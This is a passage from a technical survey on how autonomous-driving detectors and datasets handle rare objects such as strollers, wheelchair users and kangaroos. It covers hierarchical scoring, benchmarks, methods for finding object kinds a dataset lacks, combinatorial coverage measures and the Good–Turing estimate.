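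| What the detector reports for the stroller | Ordinary score | Same-branch errors ignored | All wrong names ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Missed stroller, false adult | Missed stroller | Missed stroller |
| Traffic cone | Missed stroller, false cone | Missed stroller, false cone | Missed stroller |
| Nothing | Missed stroller | Missed stroller | Missed stroller |

The partial credit goes to the adult category, and the stroller still counts as missed. At the second level, calling the stroller an adult scores the same as not detecting it, because the measure only removes the extra penalty for giving an object a related name.

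With late fusion, ignoring same-branch errors raised the score for children from 32.1 to 44.7, and ignoring all wrong names raised it to 44.9. The score for cars rose by less than a point. Ma and colleagues conclude that detectors often find rare objects but give them the name of a related category. The rise for children shows that many boxes labelled "child" were on other members of the pedestrian branch, which is slightly different. The test with perfect camera boxes is better evidence for their conclusion.

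### When a wrong name affects prediction

Misclassifying a stroller as an adult is usually harmless while someone is pushing it. The stroller moves at walking speed, so a forecast for a pedestrian would fit it well, and the car should already be avoiding the person pushing it. The error matters more if the stroller is rolling down a slope by itself, because a predictor might forecast that it will stop at the kerb, as an adult might, when it will keep rolling.

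Mistaking a bicyclist for a pedestrian may make no difference while the bicyclist waits at a red light, but it can matter if the tracker has not yet measured their speed. Suppose a bicyclist comes out from behind a parked van, 12 metres from where their path crosses the car's. At 4 metres per second, they will get there in 3 seconds. A predictor that assumes a typical walking speed of 1.3 metres per second would put their arrival about 9 seconds away, and the planner might send the car through first.

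The nuScenes tree groups objects by type and not by how they move, so hierarchical scoring does not reflect this difference. It scores a stroller labelled "adult" leniently whether or not someone is holding the handle. The tree also places bicycles on the same branch as cars, so a bicycle labelled "car" counts as a smaller error than one labelled "adult".

### One detector, two averages

The usual average over categories gives strollers as much weight as cars. An average over objects mostly reflects performance on cars because they are more common, just as a single score for all pedestrians mostly reflects performance on people who are walking.

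The figures for CCF and late fusion show how much this matters. The published averages imply that nuScenes has five common, seven medium and six rare categories. For CCF, the average over categories is

(5 × 79.8 + 7 × 56.2 + 6 × 9.2) / 18 = 47.1

Now suppose that 90 percent of the objects on a road belong to common categories, 9.5 percent to medium ones and 0.5 percent to rare ones. Weighting CCF's scores by those shares gives

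0.90 × 79.8 + 0.095 × 56.2 + 0.005 × 9.2 = 77.2

| Average | CCF | Late fusion | CCF if its rare score fell to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over categories | 47.1 | 57.0 | 44.0 |
| Over objects | 77.2 | 78.9 | 77.2 |

Late fusion scores almost 10 points higher than CCF in the first row and less than 2 points higher in the second. If CCF recognised no rare objects, the average over objects would fall by only 0.05 points. This calculation is illustrative because the shares are assumed and average precision is not a simple count of objects found.

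An average over objects describes how well a detector performs on a typical object, while an average over categories shows whether it also performs well on rare categories. Neither average accounts for the harm an error could cause, so missing a child counts the same as missing a traffic cone. Engineers therefore also need the score for each category.

### Rare situations in WOD-E2E

Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset contains 4,021 driving segments of rare situations, sorted into 11 groups. Many of these situations involve only ordinary objects, so the dataset does not measure how well detectors recognise rare ones. The cyclist group, for example, covers cyclists losing control near the car and encounters with groups of cyclists. Other groups cover construction zones, complicated intersections and vehicles that cut in. The group for unusual objects also includes flooded roads.

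A rare object can also appear in an ordinary situation. For example, a kangaroo grazing behind a roadside fence may be new to the detector, but the car can keep driving. Xu and colleagues selected situations that were difficult for the driver, so their dataset is a poor measure of how many kinds of object a detector can recognise.

The dataset's main score doesn't measure detection either. Trained raters gave three possible five-second paths for each situation a mark from 0 to 10, based mainly on safety, legality and reaction time. A model's path receives the mark s of a rated path if it stays within set distances of it, and otherwise the mark shrinks:

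score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the model's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. This ratio is calculated both along the road and across it, and d is the larger of the two. At 11 metres per second or more, the permitted distance to the side is 1 metre after three seconds. If the model is then 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10, its score at three seconds is 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. The final score uses the best match among the three paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and cannot fall below 4.

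A model could get full marks without noticing a dog beside the road if the best-rated path went straight on, or recognise the dog and still lose marks for braking too late. The entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored between 7.54 and 7.99. The highest-scoring model, Poutine, was trained with this score as its reward, so its lead may not come from recognising objects better.

### Vision-language models and rare objects

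Vision-language models learn from a much wider range of images than driving datasets contain, which should help them recognise rare objects. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) gives an example in which one of these models correctly identified a wheelchair user in a traffic lane. It also reports that detectors that can search for any category named in text often mistake wheelchairs for pedestrians or cyclists. A single example doesn't show how often vision-language models avoid this error.

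Broad training can also teach a model definitions that differ from those in a driving dataset. In nuImages, a companion to nuScenes, annotators must include the rider in the box for a bicycle. Peri shows a vision-language model that does not follow this rule, so part of its low score comes from using a different definition of "bicycle". Other errors are clearly failures of recognition. Peri also reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was highly confident in wrong answers about debris.

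Training a model to drive can weaken its response to rare objects. In *CoLT-Drive*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) inserted rare objects into 3,536 driving scenes and asked models to choose a speed and a steering action for the car. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, chose an acceptable pair of actions in 50.3 percent of cases before it was trained on driving. After standard additional training for driving, the figure fell to 32.4 percent. A method designed to preserve the model's earlier knowledge raised it to 60.8 percent. A wrong choice could mean that the model failed to recognise the object, or that it recognised the object but chose badly.

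*ReactBench-AD* (2026) tested how six driving models react to objects that appear in the car's path. Four were vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into driving decisions, and two were world-action models, which also predict how the scene will change. All six reacted weakly, and often barely at all. The researchers then briefly trained one of them, ReCogDrive, further on edited scenes that called for hard braking. Its reactions improved substantially, including to objects that were not in the new training data and in real, unedited scenes, with little loss in ordinary driving.

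Simulated driving tests also show a gap between familiar and unfamiliar situations. *BLUE* (2026) reports results on Fail2Drive, a test with animal crossings and fully blocked roads. The success rate of one model, TFv6, fell from 93.3 percent on familiar scenarios to 70.7 percent on unfamiliar ones. The BLUE model succeeded in 59.0 percent of the unfamiliar scenarios, against 55.0 percent for the model it was built on. A planner can fail at a blocked road even if the detector has identified every object on it, so these scores don't measure recognition alone.

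## How can a dataset be checked for kinds of object that nobody listed?

Engineers usually check a dataset by counting the examples of each category on its label list, which can show, for example, that strollers are rare. But if the list has no entry for wheelchair users, the count won't show whether the images contain hundreds of them or none.

Counting the words in image descriptions has the same limit, because it can only rank objects that someone mentioned. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) merged 14 driving datasets that come with written descriptions and sorted the objects into 14 kinds. Animals were the rarest kind, and geese were among the terms that hardly ever appeared. An engineer who read this could look for more examples of geese, but a kangaroo that no description mentioned would not appear in the ranking, even with a count of zero.

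### The need for an outside list

A check for missing kinds subtracts one list from another:

missing kinds = reference list − kinds found in the dataset

Suppose a dataset contains adults, children and riders. If the reference list is adults, children, riders and wheelchair users, the check returns wheelchair users. If the reference list is the dataset's own label list, it returns nothing. The reference list therefore has to come from outside the dataset, for example from a description of the roads and road users that the car must handle. The share of that list found in the dataset, here three quarters, is its specification-based coverage. (Stricter versions also count combinations, such as wheelchair users at night.)

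Safety standards require developers to check a dataset for missing kinds of object but don't list those kinds. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) explains that under ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles, a complete dataset covers the input space that the developers have defined. A dataset without night images is therefore incomplete if the car is meant to drive at night. But if the developers left an object out of the definition, a dataset without that object can still count as complete. The data requirements in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian-braking system, have a similar gap. They limit the non-pedestrian objects used in testing to types that may appear in the operational design domain, so someone first has to know which types those are.

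Experts can list kinds of object from experience. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, compiled a long list for self-driving cars, including people with impairments, draft animals, farm animals and endangered species. They warned that any such list was unlikely to be complete, and in an online excerpt they asked readers what was missing.

Searching the web draws on more people's experience, but it can find only the kinds of object that someone thinks to search for. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2017), for example, collected 951 images of unusual pedestrians by searching for phrases such as "pedestrian fall" and "dangerous bike rider".

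### Mining the web for kinds of pedestrian

In *B-AIS*, Barzamini and Rahimi (2022) automated the choice of terms. Their process lists variants of a concept, checks a dataset for them, and then tests a trained model on the same variants. One motivating example is a wheelchair user whom a model mistakes for a bicyclist because both have wheels.

The process started from the single word "pedestrian". Software looked up words that often occur within four words of "pedestrian" in Google's collection of scanned books, and used two online tools to find words with related meanings. Merging different forms of the same word left 358 terms. The software then searched Wikipedia, Britannica and Google for each term, gathered 51,963 documents, and grouped those with similar content into topics. The design also allows for mining images and video, but this experiment used only text.

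Barzamini and Rahimi list 15 broad topics. The one for walking disabilities includes "wheelchair", "leg" and "ataxia", a disorder of coordination. People who write about pedestrians also write about wheelchair users, so nobody had to think of them in advance. WordNet's one-line definition of a pedestrian would not have produced this topic.

To compare the topics with a dataset, the software needs a text description of each image. In the general design, a detector or captioning model writes these descriptions. For the experiment, Barzamini and Rahimi used a collection of Wikipedia images that already had captions. They kept the quarter of the English captions, about 1.36 million, that were closest in meaning to "pedestrian".

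A language model called Sentence-BERT then turned each caption and each topic into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software compared them by cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u and v are the two vectors, and a similarity of 1 means they point in the same direction. For each topic, the software kept only the closest images and averaged their similarity. If the average was below 0.47, it reported the topic as missing. The 407 images closest to walking disabilities averaged 0.48, just above the threshold, so the software did not report wheelchair users as missing.

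The pass is weak evidence that the dataset shows wheelchair users, because a caption about a wheelchair factory could also score well. The threshold is an average of the dataset's own scores, so unless every topic scores the same, some will fall below it however good the dataset is.

In the last step, the software searched Google for pictures of each topic, and the researchers removed irrelevant ones. This left no pictures for two topics and 311 for the other 13, including 22 for walking disabilities. A model called OFA wrote a caption for each picture, and Sentence-BERT compared the captions with the word "pedestrian". Walking disabilities had passed the dataset check but failed this model check, scoring 0.19, the lowest of the 13, against an average of 0.27.

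A low score doesn't necessarily mean that OFA missed the person. "A man in a wheelchair" is a correct caption, but it isn't close in meaning to "pedestrian". OFA captioned one picture as a group of people riding bikes down a street. After retraining, its caption described cyclists and pedestrians wearing face masks riding on a bike path. Only the second caption uses the expected word, but the first also identified the riders.

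### What the four scores measure

Barzamini and Rahimi repeated the experiment for aircraft and reported four F2 scores. F2 combines precision P and recall R, and gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

Recall here is the share of missing topics that the process flagged, and precision is the share of flagged topics that were missing. The last column of the table gives F2 recalculated from the counts in the paper's text.

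| What the process checked | Published F2 | Missing topics found | False alarms | F2 from these counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset, pedestrians | 95% | 5 of 6 | 1 | 83% |
| Model, pedestrians | 85% | 7 of 8 | 2 | 85% |
| Dataset, aircraft | 45% | 1 of 3 | 1 | 36% |
| Model, aircraft | 72% | 5 of 7 | 3 | 69% |

The published F2 score of 95 percent is based on a recall of 100 percent, which conflicts with finding five of the six topics. The paper's topic averages suggest that the process found only four, which would lower F2 to 69 percent.

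The scores also depend on how the researchers decided which topics were really missing. For the dataset, a second script counted how often each topic's words appeared in longer descriptions of the Wikipedia pages. The result therefore compares one text search with another, and nobody looked through the images for wheelchair users.

The standard for the model is harder to defend. Two people from outside the project checked whether each picture showed a pedestrian, and 91 percent of the walking-disability pictures did. Barzamini and Rahimi then counted a topic as missed by the model if its pictures showed pedestrians more often than average. Because this standard depends only on the pictures, even a model that described them all perfectly would be counted as missing the same topics. The 85 percent therefore doesn't show that the model had trouble with the flagged topics.

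Barzamini and Rahimi retrained OFA on 1,502 images from five flagged topics, and its score for walking disabilities rose from 0.19 to 0.31. But the average gain was 0.07 on the five topics and 0.08 on the eight they had not targeted, so OFA may simply have learned to use the word "pedestrian" more often.

### The same method on driving datasets

*CADE*, a companion study by Barzamini and Rahimi (2022), applied the first half of the method to images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and Caltech, which are closer to self-driving than the Wikipedia pictures and captioning model. These images had no captions, so a detector trained on everyday photographs named the objects in them, and the software searched for those names in the topics.

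The three datasets missed 48 percent of the pedestrian topics, including the whole branch on walking disabilities. *PMMA* (2026) introduces a dataset of people using mobility aids and reports that no earlier public dataset both showed people with a variety of wheelchairs, walkers and canes in real outdoor conditions and supported detection and tracking.

EuroCity Persons, however, has a label for wheelchairs. Its annotators presumably expected to need it, so the detector may have missed wheelchair users in the images. Barzamini and Rahimi acknowledge that a poorly trained detector could account for some of the gaps. A team that relied on the result might pay for new recordings of a group already in its dataset. Mistaking a bicycle for a wheelchair is worse, because it could hide a real gap.

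The 48 percent also includes topics that no street image could cover. The software collected pages about random walks, a subject in mathematics, and produced a topic containing "Markov", "Brownian" and "diffusion". The researchers interpreted this topic as pedestrians who walk unpredictably and counted it as missing. Five doctoral students who reviewed a sample of the pedestrian topics agreed with 72 percent of the links between words and topics, so a person needs to check the list before anyone acts on it.

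### Classes from traffic law

Web text can supply a list of pedestrian types, but it doesn't show which types need their own category. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) use traffic law to decide this in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, with the German road traffic regulations as their example.

They first extracted everything the law requires a car to do and linked each requirement to the objects it mentions. For example, the rule that vehicles must let pedestrians cross at a pedestrian crossing means that the car has to recognise pedestrians, crossings and the carriageway. This gives each kind of object a set of required behaviours. Two kinds share a legal class only if their sets are identical:

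same class if B(x) = B(y)

Here B(x) is everything the car must do in response to object x. The classes form a tree whose root is the class of objects for which the law requires nothing. Each new class goes below an existing class whose requirements it shares and adds to. If several classes qualify equally well, the method uses the penalties for breaking the rules to choose between them.

A simplified example shows what this means for riders.

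| Object | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Wild animal | Avoid a collision |
| Person riding a bicycle | Avoid a collision; give way where the rules require it |
| Person on foot | Avoid a collision; give way where the rules require it; let them cross at a pedestrian crossing |

If the law gives people on foot a right at crossings that it doesn't give to people riding across, the two need separate classes, even though both are people and look alike from behind. An engineer who wants to merge them has to show that the car would never need to treat them differently, whereas the subcase assumption usually puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to separate them.

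The legal step produced 39 classes. Mori and colleagues then added six by dividing some of these according to how severe a collision would be and how erratically the object might move, as animals and children can. A final step added the names of objects in the law and in existing datasets, because a legal class can contain things that look nothing alike, such as trees and walls. The paper gives totals of 49 legal and safety categories and 100 perceptual ones, although its step-by-step counts add up to 45 and 80. By either count, the list is far longer than the 23 categories in nuScenes.

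The legal tree is also stricter about wrong names than the nuScenes scoring that gives partial credit for related ones. Mori and colleagues found that most confusions between legal classes would lead the car to break a rule. They found only two cases where the car could safely fall back on a cautious guess. They also note that the direction of an error matters, since mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse.

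The method leaves out attributes that change over time, such as the colour of a traffic light, so it gives little guidance on someone who gets off a bicycle and pushes it, as the woman in Tempe was doing. Mori and colleagues applied it to only one country's law and did not test whether training a detector on their classes would make driving safer.

### Planning recordings from the operational design domain

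A list of classes is of limited use if the recording vehicle never goes where the objects are. Most public driving datasets come from cars, so *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) works out what a dataset for trucks and trams in the German city of Darmstadt would need, starting from the jobs those vehicles have to do.

One team began with situations that are hard for a truck or tram, such as turning between narrow streets or meeting traffic where tram tracks cross a road. They broke each situation into parts using a six-layer model, which covers the road network, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. They then added the vehicle and the interactions between road users, which gave them a description of everything the dataset should contain.

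Next, they compared this description with existing datasets. Software used the GPS positions recorded in nuScenes and TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from a truck in Bavaria, to look up the roads in OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map. The same lookup within 10 kilometres of central Darmstadt showed where to find what the datasets lacked.

Roundabouts are a clear example, because a long vehicle has little room to turn in them. Kroth and colleagues found four in the nuScenes recordings, ten in TruckScenes, and 33 around Darmstadt that trucks could use. They also found 49 tram crossings. They could then send a truck to chosen places, check what it recorded, and repeat this for anything still missing.

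This reveals gaps that a label list would miss. nuScenes has no label for roundabouts, so counting its boxes could not have shown that the dataset contained only four. The process also uses recorded positions instead of a model's description of the images, which avoids the detector errors that affect *CADE*, although volunteers' maps can be wrong or out of date.

The process is much weaker for moving objects. Kroth and colleagues rate these as very well annotated in existing datasets but hard to plan for, because nobody can know which ones will appear during a recording. A map can show where roundabouts and cycle paths are, but not whether a bicyclist or wheelchair user will be there when the truck arrives. So far, the team has published a sample of its recordings but no test of whether they improve a detector.

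### Kinds that are too rare for the sources

Every outside list has its own gaps. Barzamini and Rahimi searched English text, so their topics reflect what English speakers write about. Rare kinds can also disappear during processing. In *CADE*, the software reduced 843 pedestrian topics to 452 by merging similar ones, starting with the least frequent. A rarely mentioned kind of pedestrian could therefore be merged into a larger topic that resembles it, which would introduce the subcase assumption automatically.

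Video can fill some of these gaps, because people share footage of strange events that they would never write an encyclopedia entry about. To build the catalogue of road hazards in *Systematizing the Unusual*, Czarnecki (2026) first paired elements, such as "manhole", with guidewords, such as "exploding", and kept the plausible combinations, which gave about 100 hazards. He then searched for public dashcam clips and other recordings of them, and kept finding hazards that were not on the list. The catalogue now has 347 hazards, about 70 percent of which came from the recordings.

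That is strong evidence that careful brainstorming misses a great deal, even with help from language models, which Czarnecki used in the first step, but we can't tell from it how many hazards are still missing. Most of the recordings come from the United States and Canada, and some events are much easier to film than others. Czarnecki expects the catalogue to remain incomplete. He relies on people to annotate the recordings because vision-language models often misidentify objects in unusual scenes.

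### Would these checks have found riders and kangaroos?

None of these researchers tested their method on a pedestrian dataset with the riders removed or on Volvo's moose footage, so the answers below are inferences from how each method works.

| Source of the list | Riders missing from a pedestrian dataset | Kangaroos missing from a car developed in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Web text (Barzamini and Rahimi) | Probably, if someone checks individual words | Possibly, if the search starts from "animal" |
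| Traffic law (Mori and colleagues) | Yes, as a separate class | Probably not |
| Operational design domain (Kroth and colleagues) | Yes, as a requirement | Only if someone adds Australian animals to the domain |
| Guidewords and video (Czarnecki) | Yes | Only as a "large" or "exotic" animal |

Riders are the easier case because they appear in writing, laws and dashcam footage, but the web method could still miss them. It grouped "rider" and "bicycle" with "baby" and "stroller" in a topic about children, so a dataset with many strollers might pass the check without containing a single bicyclist. The process did flag this topic in the Wikipedia experiment, but the researchers counted it as a false alarm.

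Barzamini and Rahimi also count bicyclists as pedestrians, and criticise WordNet for excluding them. If their process had found that riders were missing, the natural fix would have been to add pictures of them labelled as pedestrians. The legal method would instead have required a separate class.

Kangaroos are harder because most of these lists name only general categories. A dataset with thousands of moose and no kangaroos would satisfy a rule about wild animals. The safety step might separate animals by size or erratic movement, but it wouldn't identify kangaroos as animals to film. Czarnecki's catalogue includes "large animal on road" and "exotic animal on road" without naming species, and a kangaroo would count as exotic in Ontario but not outside Canberra, where kangaroos are common.

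A web search for kinds of animal would probably find kangaroos, along with elephants, penguins and hundreds of others. Engineers would then have to work out which ones matter in the operational design domain, and a map of Australian roads would not help them decide.

Local collision records could help identify kinds of object that nobody listed. Some are specific to an animal and a country, such as the kangaroo-strike count that Volvo cited in 2015. A team that added the animals in these records to its reference list whenever it entered a new market would have found kangaroos near the top of the Australian records. The records would be less help with animals that cars seldom hit.

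## How much of the driving world does a dataset cover?

A dataset can contain every kind of object on a reference list and still lack important combinations, such as wheelchair users at night. Engineers can count these gaps with combinatorial coverage, a measure from software testing. A program may handle two inputs correctly when they occur separately but fail when they occur together, and a detector can fail similarly.

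### Counting combinations

Engineers choose some attributes, such as the light or the viewing angle, and list the values each can take. They then count combinations of t values, each from a different attribute. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the t-way coverage of a dataset D as

CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|

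Here U_t is the set of all valid combinations, D_t is the set of combinations that appear in the dataset, and the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set.

Suppose annotators record three attributes for every person: road user (walking, riding or wheelchair), light (day or night) and view (front, rear or side). The number of possible pairs is

(3 × 2) + (3 × 3) + (2 × 3) = 21

If the dataset has no riders seen from behind and no wheelchair users at night, it contains 19 of the 21 pairs.

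| What the engineers count | Present | Possible | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Pairs | 19 | 21 | 90% |
| All three attributes together | At most 13 | 18 | At most 72% |
| Pairs, with e-scooter riders added to the list | 19 | 26 | 73% |

The last row describes the same images as the second. Adding e-scooter riders to the list creates five new pairs, two with light and three with view, and the dataset contains none of them.

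An engineer can also raise the score by merging riders with walkers, without collecting any new images. That leaves 16 possible pairs, and the dataset lacks only wheelchair users at night, so coverage rises to 15/16, or 94 percent. Because this treats riders as a subcase of walkers, the calculation no longer counts the missing riders.

The formula counts only valid combinations, so someone has to rule out the impossible ones. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, note that a coverage tool might generate a request for images of sunny weather with snow and a rainbow. They recommend filtering such requests by how likely the combination is and how hard it would be to record.

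### How many attributes to combine

In *Leveraging Combinatorial Testing for Safety-Critical Computer Vision Datasets* (2020), Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues use coverage to decide what to record next. They point out that a pedestrian detector has to cope with different clothing, body sizes, times of day, intersections, backgrounds and weather, and that no test set could include every combination. Ten attributes with three values each have 59,049 full combinations but only 405 pairs of values, and every image contains 45 of those pairs.

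Evidence that small combinations of factors are enough comes from ordinary software. *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?* (Kuhn, 2024) summarises work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 15 years of medical device recalls. A single factor caused 65 percent of the software faults, and one or two factors caused 96 percent. In other kinds of software, NIST found no failure that depended on more than six factors.

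Ordinary software usually fails every time the triggering inputs occur, so one test can reveal the fault. A detector may be less consistent, finding one rider at night and missing the next.

Even a dataset that covers every pair of factors can miss larger combinations. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* describes a fatal Tesla crash that involved four factors: a white truck, a bright sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car. A dataset could include all six pairs of these factors but have no image with all four.

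### Comparing training data with the place of use

Ordinary coverage requires a list of everything possible. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure that compares two datasets instead. If P_t is the set of combinations recorded where the car will drive, and T_t is the set in the training data, then

set-difference coverage = |P_t \ T_t| / |P_t|

The numerator is the number of combinations in P_t that are missing from T_t. Unlike with ordinary coverage, a lower result is better, and 0 means that the training data contains every combination recorded at the place of use.

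Suppose test drives in a new city record 25 of the 26 pairs, missing only wheelchair users at night. The training data lacks six of those 25 pairs (riders from behind and the five pairs with e-scooter riders), so the result is 6/25, or 24 percent. In the opposite direction the result is zero, because the test drives recorded every pair in the training data.

The calculation still depends on how objects are labeled. If annotators in the city label e-scooter riders as pedestrians, the difference falls to 1/20, or 5 percent, although the car will meet just as many scooters.

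The attributes should also describe the sensors. Kroth and colleagues include the sensor configuration in a dataset's description because a detector trained on images from a passenger car may work less well on images from a truck, which are taken from a different viewpoint.

The original example of set-difference coverage used satellite images, not driving data. The researchers trained one model to detect whether an image contained an aircraft using 21,151 images from Southern California, and another using 10,849 from Northern California. The southern model lost accuracy in the north, but the northern model did not lose accuracy in the south, despite having about half as many training images.

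To explain this, they described each image by 12 features and divided each into three ranges. Kuhn reports that 12 percent of the pairs of feature ranges found in the northern data were missing from the southern data, while 2 percent of those found in the southern data were missing from the northern data. According to Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in slides also titled *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, the northern images covered 93 percent of the possible combinations and the southern images covered 83 percent.

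The smaller dataset was more varied, which plausibly explains why it transferred better. But this is only one comparison between two datasets, and even a measure with no predictive value would have a 50% chance of matching the result.

### An experiment with rotated digits

Cody and colleagues also made comparisons using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how much ink it had, and its region on a map where a second neural network had placed similar images close together.

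| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from the rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from the upright images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the values in the third column rise, and Cody and colleagues conclude that coverage correlates with error. They cite this result in reply to critics who found no such correlation, but those critics measured coverage inside neural networks rather than in the data.

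For a car entering a new place, however, the last column matters more, because it shows what the training data lacks. The share of new combinations is 7 percent at 15, 60 and 75 degrees, while accuracy at those angles is 95, 27 and 20 percent, so the share did not predict the network's accuracy in this experiment.

The measure worked better for picking out difficult images. At 45 degrees, the network recognised 18 percent of the images that contained at least one pair missing from its training data, and 49 percent of the others. It still failed on about half of the images with no missing pairs.

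The correlation depended on the choice of attributes. It disappeared without the map region, because rotating a digit barely changes its ink or its loops. Similarly, a set of kangaroo images labelled only by light and weather could reach 100 percent coverage even if no image showed a kangaroo hopping.

Cody and colleagues also compared a training set of 9,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees with one of 12,000 digits rotated by 0, 15 or 30 degrees. On 30,000 new images rotated by 30, 45 or 60 degrees, their results imply an accuracy of 73 percent for the network trained on the first set and 85 percent for the one trained on the second. The second set left 232 test images with missing pairs, compared with 1,337 for the first. But the second set was also a third larger and included one of the tested angles, so better coverage may not be the main reason for the gain.

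Later work on RarePlanes, another collection of aircraft images, tested which attributes are worth tracking. In their 2024 slides, Lanus and colleagues report that leaving certain hours of the day or types of landscape out of the training data had a statistically significant effect, but leaving out certain camera angles did not. Engineers working on driving data would have to test which attributes matter to their own detector.

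### How often each combination appears

A combination that appears once adds as much to coverage as one that appears 10,000 times. EuroCity Persons has riders and pedestrians by day and by night, so it covers all four pairs. But its 1,564 riders at night make up only 0.7 percent of the people in it. If the night images had the same share of riders as the whole dataset, they would contain about 3,060.

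Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, deal with this by setting a minimum number of examples for each combination. If the minimum were 2,000, EuroCity Persons would cover three of the four pairs. Cheng et al. also built a prototype that generates test cases for a camera-based object detector in a self-driving system.

Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) extended NIST's coverage measures to count how often each combination occurs. Another version compares these frequencies between members and non-members of a class. It could show, for example, that a training set has far more pedestrians than riders at night. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* illustrates this comparison with hardware security components, not road users.

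Balancing the frequencies doesn't always help. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested several classical machine-learning algorithms on one open-source dataset whose combinations were unevenly represented. As the imbalance grew, performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. Standard methods for ranking the importance of features did not predict which imbalances would matter. This was a pilot study, but it is a reason to test a detector on rare combinations instead of inferring its performance from how often they appear in the data.

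Evidence from outside driving suggests that filling a gap in a dataset can improve a model's results for the group that was poorly covered. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, a 2018 study that used criminal records, found that a classifier with acceptable results on a random test set could do badly on minority groups. Adding the missing data improved its results for those groups.

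### Coverage measured on driving data

Some studies have measured coverage of road scenes, but mostly of traffic situations rather than kinds of object. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares Argoverse, a dataset of real driving, with scenes from the CARLA simulator. It searches both sets of scenes for typical situations defined by hand, such as following another vehicle or changing lanes. Overall coverage was 62 percent, and the simulated scenes almost completely lacked one situation, a vehicle pulling out of the lane ahead at an intersection.

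Sahu and Carlan used coverage and other measures to enlarge two test sets, one of German traffic signs and one of railway tracks. The models did worse on the enlarged sets, revealing weaknesses that hadn't shown up on the original images.

Combinatorial methods have also worked in tests of driving software. In a study that NIST lists, Klück and colleagues (2023) found every type of fault they were looking for by testing three-way combinations. Random testing and a search-based method did not do so in all the experiments. The experiments tested how driving functions behave, so they don't show that a training set with full three-way coverage produces a better detector.

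Measuring the coverage of an image dataset is laborious because someone has to label the attributes. In *SCOUT* (2025), a vision-language model learns from a small set of human labels and then labels many more scenes. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* uses similar models to label street images, then searches for combinations of attributes on which a detector does badly. It also corrects for wrong labels.

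All of these methods count combinations of attributes that someone chose beforehand. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) introduces a test for software that compares two sets of road images and describes in words how their objects differ. Such software could point out e-scooters even if the images had no label for them, provided it recognised them.

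### Estimating what is still unseen

A dataset also contains some evidence about the kinds of object it lacks. If many kinds appear only once, others have probably been missed by chance. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, turns this idea into a number:

chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / N

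N₁/N estimates the share of new encounters that will involve a kind of object missing from the dataset, where N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and N is the total number of observations. If engineers record 6,000 encounters with objects and see 12 kinds once each, the estimate is 12/6,000, or 0.2 percent, which is about one new encounter in 500.

Removing one of the 6,000 encounters at random shows why this works. The removed encounter's kind will be absent from the other 5,999 only if it was one of the 12 whose kind was seen once, a chance of 12 in 6,000. The next encounter on the road should be about as likely to be of a new kind.

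The estimate gives the total probability of all unseen kinds, but not how many there are or how dangerous they might be. A total of 0.2 percent could come from 20 kinds that each make up one encounter in 10,000, or from 2,000 kinds that each make up one in a million.

The estimate also assumes that encounters are independent, an assumption that driving data easily violates. A camera that films a wombat for three seconds at ten frames per second produces 30 boxes from a single encounter. If every rare object stayed in view for several frames, counting each box as an encounter would make N₁ zero, and so the estimate would be zero too.

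Annotators must also distinguish the kinds. If they label every creature "animal", a wombat adds nothing to N₁ once the dataset contains a dog.

Finally, the estimate assumes that future encounters come from the same mix of objects as past ones, which is no longer true when a car moves from Sweden to Australia. Suppose the 6,000 encounters took place on Swedish roads, and that one roadside object in 200 outside Canberra is a kangaroo. Kangaroos alone would make up 0.5 percent of encounters there, more than double the 0.2 percent estimated for all unseen kinds. More driving in Sweden would make that estimate more precise but no more relevant to Australia, and Volvo's engineers could not have predicted trouble with kangaroos from any statistic gathered on Swedish roads.

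Abrecht and colleagues distinguish this kind of mismatch between places from changes over time, such as the arrival of a new technology. For example, e-scooters would appear less often in a dataset recorded before they became common than they do on the road now.

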